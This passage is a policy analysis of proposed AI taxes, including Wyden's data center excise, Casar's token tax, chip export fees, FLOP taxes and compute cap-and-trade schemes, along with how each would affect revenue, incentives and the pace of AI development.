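Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. About $26 billion would come in the first four years, and from 2034 the government would collect less than under current law. By then companies would be claiming the deductions they had to postpone, and Lautz and colleagues assume that the investment affected by the bill declines after 2030. If the investment boom lasted longer, revenue would fall below current-law levels later.

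Their estimate depends heavily on guesses about which data centers would qualify. In the central case, half of them pass the 20% threshold and a tenth have the environmental rating. Other assumptions give totals from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion. The shares they give imply that all three cases start from roughly $144 billion of equipment investment in 2027. That is about a quarter of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs, in a forecast they quote, expects a few hyperscalers to invest in 2026. Much of that money goes to buildings, foreign sites and other things the bill would not cover, but the revenue could still be higher than any of the three estimates.

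The bill would also shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. Including this effect lowers the ten-year revenue estimate to $18.2 billion. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 0.05% is $15 billion a year, so even a fraction of that could eventually outweigh the bill's mostly temporary gain. This is a stronger argument against the bill than the paper's warning that data centers might move abroad, which comes with no estimate.

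### Wyden's tax on data center receipts

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to end bonus depreciation for data centers and add a new tax. The committee's Democratic staff outlined the plan in August 2026 in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Funds that receive tax relief for investing in poor areas known as Opportunity Zones could no longer put money into new data centers. Real estate investment trusts, which generally pay no corporate tax on income they pass on to shareholders, could no longer count rent from new data centers towards that favourable treatment.

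The staff argue that companies are building so fast that they need no incentive. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* replies that these are general rules for all kinds of investment, and that excluding one industry creates "discriminatory tax penalties". Any business can use bonus depreciation, but that does not answer the staff's point about need. If hyperscalers would build the same data centers anyway, the deduction costs the government money without adding any investment.

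The new tax would be an excise on data center operators' gross receipts, meaning their sales with no deduction for costs. The staff propose a "low single-digit rate" without choosing a number. The data center's owner would usually owe the tax, but if another company runs the data center and sells its services, that company would owe it instead.

Three kinds of site would be exempt:

- internet infrastructure
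- small in-house IT departments that serve a company's own workforce, if the company does not sell AI or cloud services
- small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler

Data centers with older equipment would also owe less tax, because the staff date the present boom from the end of 2023. The reduction equals the share of a data center's assets, at original cost, that went into service before 2024. In the staff's example, the tax on a data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would fall by 20%. The reduction would shrink as an operator replaced its old servers, and the largest companies would not get it.

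A tax on sales would miss a company that runs its own AI model in its own data center, because it sells no computing and the data center has no receipts. Companies could also avoid the tax by charging a subsidiary very little, or by guaranteeing the loans for a data center that somebody else formally owns. The staff would therefore calculate a minimum taxable amount from the data center's costs, including rent, wages, electricity and part of the price of the buildings and equipment, plus a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

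Suppose a hyperscaler's data center costs $800 million a year, including a share of the hardware cost, and the law sets the margin at 25%. The minimum taxable amount is then $1 billion. At a rate of 3%, the company owes $30 million even if it uses all the computing itself. If it rents out the whole site for $1.2 billion, it owes $36 million. A company whose receipts rise and fall around the minimum might get a limited credit to keep it from overpaying over several years.

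The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also apply to any data center that does more than half its work for one customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. For these companies, the excise is close to a direct tax on compute, since they owe it whether or not they sell what the computing produces.

A tax on receipts takes the largest share of profit from operators with thin margins. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% or even 200% of net income. An operator with $100 of sales and $90 of costs would pay $4 out of a $10 profit, while one with $98 of costs would owe the same $4 on a $2 profit. The second operator would have to raise its prices or close, but a hyperscaler with high margins could absorb the tax. The staff expect the largest companies to bear most of the burden,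 though some of it would probably reach smaller companies that rent computing from them.

Data centers abroad are the main unsolved problem, because a company could serve American customers from Canada and owe nothing. The staff write that this "merits further consideration" and that the American lead in data centers and other barriers to moving may limit the damage. They are more definite about data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services to American customers. If an operator claimed that its satellite was foreign, American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments.

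The discussion draft that the staff had promised for the autumn came out on October 23, 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the draft would also end research and development tax credits for data centers, but gives no rate for the excise. Wyden released the draft with a separate bill to extend unemployment insurance and support workers who retrain after losing their jobs to AI, and the excise is meant to fund such help. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supports the excise and also asked for a tax on data centers' energy use, with a lower rate for operators that bring down household electricity prices.

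### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

Ramzanali also lists a tariff or an export fee on AI chips. The Trump administration has tried both. American companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and in April 2025 the administration extended this requirement to Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, two chips with limited performance. In August it agreed to grant licences, and the companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

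Lawyers quickly raised two objections. The first is based on the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a harbour tax on exports violated this clause, because exporters paid a percentage of their cargo's value rather than a price for the port services they used. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect. The second is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for processing or considering an export licence application.

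One defence of the arrangement was that the companies had agreed to pay, which would make it a contract rather than a tax. But they could not sell the chips without a government licence. A stronger defence may be that the chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip shipped straight to China is not exported from an American state. The companies had little reason to challenge the arrangement in court, because they wanted to make the sales.

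The sums were small. At the end of August 2025, Nvidia told investors that it had not shipped any H20 chips under the new licences and that the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15% payment. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips in the following quarter, 15% of which is $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, 15% of which would be a little under $60 million.

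In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. This time the administration used a firmer legal basis, a 1962 law that allows tariffs for national security. Under that law, Trump imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and the MI308. Because the Commerce Department's new export rule requires independent testing in the United States before such chips go to China, they travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the tariff, and then to China. Chips for American data centers are exempt.

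An import tariff avoids both the ban on export taxes and the limit on licence fees, at least in form. A court might still ask whether a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax. Unlike the proposals in Congress, the tariff spares American developers and raises costs for Chinese ones. Its revenue depends partly on the Chinese government, which in 2025 discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

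## Taxes on computation and tokens, and their use to slow AI development

A FLOP tax would charge for the arithmetic itself instead of the chips or the electricity. For most language models, two rules of thumb give the number of operations:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, a model performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Training repeats these steps and then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count.

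The rate in the table, 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP, is invented.

| Activity | FLOP | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | $600,000 |
| Run that model for a million tokens | 2 × 10^17 | $0.02 |
| Have it write a trillion tokens of training text | 2 × 10^23 | $20,000 |
| Train a model with 10 billion parameters on that text | 6 × 10^22 | $6,000 |

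The total tax on using the large model equals the tax on training it after 30 trillion tokens, three times the amount of training text. For a popular model, most of the tax revenue would therefore come from inference.

A fixed tax per FLOP, like a fixed charge per token, becomes a larger share of the price as computation gets cheaper. If 10^18 FLOP costs $1 to rent and better chips halve that price every two years, a $0.10 tax rises from 10% of the price to 80% in six years. A government could keep lowering the rate to match, but the tax would then be close to a tax on value.

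Operations also differ in precision. Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers make each operation cheaper but less exact. A flat tax per operation would be proportionally highest on the cheapest operations. A developer could also switch to whole numbers and claim to perform no floating-point operations. American export rules for chips multiply the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, and a tax could do the same.

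The last two rows of the table show distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The tax comes to $26,000, compared with $600,000 for training the large model, though the small model may pick up much of the large model's ability. If the large model runs abroad, the tax falls to $6,000.

Cloud providers meter their customers, but a company with its own machines would have to report its own use. Inspectors could at least find the machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale development needs physical equipment in large data centers, which makes compute easier to monitor than data or algorithms. This doesn't help with data centers in other countries, where a developer can train a model and then bring it home as a file. Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?* warns that developers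 may move their heaviest computation to low-tax countries unless governments coordinate.

### Taxing tokens where people use them

A token tax largely avoids the location problem. If an AI company bills a user in Greece, Greece can tax the sale wherever the data center is. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of the tax's two main advantages, because countries without AI companies of their own would also collect revenue. The other is enforcement, for which they propose three stages:

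1. The cloud provider counts tokens in its own logs, and the tax office compares this count with the AI company's.
2. If that fails, the company pays on the average number of tokens for its type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price.
3. If that fails too, the company must show outside auditors how its model produced the answers.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now only the third would work, and companies would resist it to protect trade secrets. A company can split the same text into tokens in several ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or run up reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. Some companies own both the model and the cloud. Irwin and colleagues would hold these companies to the same rules, but then no independent party would do the first count.

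Much of this matters only if the tax depends on the number of tokens, and Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the bill. A company that overstated its token count to overcharge customers would also raise its own tax, unless it kept false books, which tax inspectors already encounter with ordinary sales taxes. Invoices would be enough to assess the tax on most sales, but they would not help with free chatbots or with companies that run an openly available model on their own machines. To detect those companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips and on monitoring built into the hardware, though both are elaborate measures for collecting a sales tax.

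A more basic objection is that a token doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work. Irwin and colleagues raise this problem for a tax on FLOPs. If a developer improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the operations, the tax falls by half, although the code replaces as much human work as before. They write that the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the payment under their own percentage tax would also fall if the developer passed the savings on to customers.

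The number of tokens per task also varies. Squire Patton Boggs notes that less efficient models generate far more tokens for the same task. Coding agents use more tokens per request than chatbots. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* cautions that growth in tokens does not mean people finish more work.

Small countries might also face retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the sales of its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure over token taxes. They suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did on privacy.

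### The Casar bill

Representative Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. Its official title in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage", but the bill taxes the value of tokens, not their number. Thomson Reuters defines tokens as discrete units of data. The exact definition matters less than it would under a tax on the number of tokens, because splitting a text into twice as many pieces doesn't change its value.

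According to PRIA's legislation tracker summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an AI company would pay 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes each year, or 3% of its combined revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

A company with $10 billion of token value and $8 billion of transactions would owe $240 million, because the amount based on transactions is $240 million and the amount based on tokens is only $200 million. The token amount is larger only when token value exceeds transactions by more than half, or $12 billion for this company. The token amount would work as a backstop, like Wyden's minimum for data centers, if it covers tokens that a company gives away or uses itself. PRIA's phrase "tokens processed" suggests that it does, though *Casar Leads Introduction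 of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to tokens that companies sell. Taxing unsold tokens would require an estimate of their market value.

The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both increase when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The increase applies whatever the cause of unemployment, so a banking crisis that put millions out of work would raise the tax on AI just as AI companies' customers were cutting back. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

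Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a separate rule because their developers may have no sales to tax. A company that deploys such a model would pay the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that runs one to help its accountants would owe nothing, but if it later left two accounting jobs unfilled, the tax office would have to decide whether the model was the reason. A tax on layoffs has the same problem of proof. Businesses would also have a reason to switch from paid services to open-weight models, since paid services are taxed however the customer uses them.

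All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to create jobs of at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage and paid family leave. At the lowest rate, $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. More than 7 million people are out of work at an unemployment rate of 4.3%. The program would need much higher rates or much larger AI sales to replace jobs on the scale its sponsors fear losing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the founder of DuckDuckGo, a search company that is investing in AI features, is willing to pay a higher rate of 10% on its token usage.

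The bill went to two House committees. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Putting a price on danger

Casar's rates depend on unemployment, but a Pigouvian rate should equal the cost one more unit of an activity imposes on other people. If each extra megawatt-hour a data center uses adds $5 to its neighbours' bills, the tax should be $5 per megawatt-hour. The operator will then use the power only for work worth more than the price of the electricity plus the tax.

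Such a rate is much harder to set for a catastrophe. Suppose training the large model in the table adds one chance in a million of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million, and the tax should be about 17 cents per 10^18 FLOP. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the tax should be about $17. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to choose between these rates.

Compute is also a rough proxy for danger. A model that forecasts the weather may take more operations to train than one that helps people write malicious software, and distillation can put dangerous abilities into a small model. A flat FLOP tax gives no discount for safeguards, and it also taxes the computation developers use in safety tests.

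In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) try to match taxes to harms. They would tax use when the harm grows with use and customers have less harmful alternatives. They would put the tax closer to development when the harm is hard to reverse, as when a developer releases a powerful model without safeguards. They warn that a single rate on data centers' water use could misprice the harm, because a gallon does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. They regard privacy violations and discrimination as poor candidates for any tax, because pricing them would imply that some amount is acceptable.

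To address the risks of very large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the exceptional profits of large developers. They doubt that a compute threshold would last, because companies would restructure to stay just below it. They acknowledge that a profits tax would not price any particular harm, so a developer would gain nothing by building a safer model. Their practical argument for taxes is that Congress can pass them with a simple majority through a budget procedure, while most safety rules would need 60 votes in the Senate.

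A tax meant to slow a race between developers would fall on the largest training runs, because these produce the new models. If it started at 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the run in the table would be exempt, and so would nearly all university research. A tax on inference falls on everyday uses such as translation and hospital paperwork. It slows development only indirectly, by leaving developers with less income to spend on the next model. It might even encourage training, because training would become the cheaper use of chips a developer already owns.

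Training and inference are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well, which is training. Developers also use AI agents for their own research, and that inference speeds up work on the next model, just as a training run does. A training tax that ignored both uses of inference would miss a growing part of the computation used to develop AI.

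Discouraging technology that replaces workers is a different aim from slowing AI as a whole. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Steering Technological Progress*, argue that governments should favour inventions that raise the demand for labour when it is costly to compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. They find that the gains from such steering grow as technology reduces the value of labour, but only up to a point, after which governments should rely more on redistribution. A compute tax is poorly suited to such steering because it does not single out automation. Casar's rule for open-weight models does take into account a model's effect on the workforce, but this makes the tax hard to administer.

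### Whether a tax would slow the race

A developer with $1.1 billion for a training run could buy $1 billion of compute under a 10% tax, about 9% less than without it. If the compute in the largest runs quadruples every year, the tax would delay the developer by less than a month. A 100% tax would halve the compute and delay the developer by six months. Either delay happens once, and growth then continues at its old pace, so a government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep raising the rate.

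Even this assumes a fixed budget. If investors believe that the first company to build a much better model will earn tens of billions, they will put in the extra $100 million. Smaller developers may be unable to raise the money, and the tax would then reduce the number of competitors without slowing the leaders.

Also, a tax in one country would not apply to developers elsewhere. ITIF raises this objection about investment, but it is more serious for a tax meant to reduce danger, because the most advanced model might come from a country with weaker safety rules. If every developer paid the tax, none would fall behind the others because of it. Windfall Trust reads Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework as supporting a slowdown if job displacement outpaces the economy's ability to adjust and the slowdown applies uniformly to all firms.

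### A tradable cap on compute

Under cap-and-trade, a government issues permits for a fixed total amount of compute, and companies buy and sell them at a price set by the market. A rich developer can still get more compute, but only if another company uses less. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a limit on quantity works better than a tax when damage grows rapidly once the quantity gets too high. People who fear a catastrophe from AI believe AI is such a case.

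The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes a cap that covers only high-stakes training runs and takes safeguards into account. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would need permits for 3 × 10^24 FLOP with a multiplier of one half, and for 12 × 10^24 with a multiplier of two. This corrects a main fault of the flat FLOP tax, which ignores differences in risk, but a great deal of money would depend on the evaluators' judgement. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar market to reward efficiency, reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete.

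The most detailed plan is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, they enforce the deal by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing the existing ones and moving them all to data centers that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

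The participating countries then let their production of computing hardware and robots grow at most fourfold each year, according to the passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. Rodriguez and Cox describe a stricter limit of one doubling a year. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, so permits for all 80 million would cost $16 trillion, more than half of current annual US GDP. The proceeds fund a citizens' dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033.

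Even the stricter limit would let computing power grow very fast. A separate ceiling on how capable models may be, which both countries raise at the same rate, restrains dangerous AI. A tax could replace the permits as a source of money, but it could not replace the ceiling or the inspections.

Critics doubt the plan's economics and politics. Windfall Trust's newsletter reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind questions whether permit revenue alone could fund so much welfare spending. It also reports that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought fears that if the deal collapsed after years of adding chips while holding back better algorithms, AI could improve far more suddenly than it would have without the deal. *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* objects that the arrangement would make it easy for either country to cripple the other's economy. The plan might also have to reach beyond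 data centers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might need to require permits for ordinary computer chips or a redesign that makes them useless for training AI.

### Earmarking money for safety

Tax revenue goes into the general budget unless a law earmarks it. To earmark revenue for safety research, Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to run it and decide whether Congress must approve the spending each year. It would also have to define safety research, because a company might seek public money for work that makes its model follow instructions more reliably, which also makes the model easier to sell. Congress could still cut the agency's ordinary budget by the amount earmarked.

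Casar would spend the revenue on jobs, and Wyden wants to help displaced workers. Faivre and Cen come closest to a safety levy by proposing that AI taxes pay for public oversight, including audits, incident reporting, research infrastructure and tools for testing models. Their precedent is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates tobacco partly with fees from tobacco companies.

A small tax could fund the government office that tests advanced AI models. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for that office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the invented FLOP rate, 17 training runs like the one in the table would cover the center's $10 million. A 0.1% tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $100 million, and the rate would be too low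 to slow any developer down.
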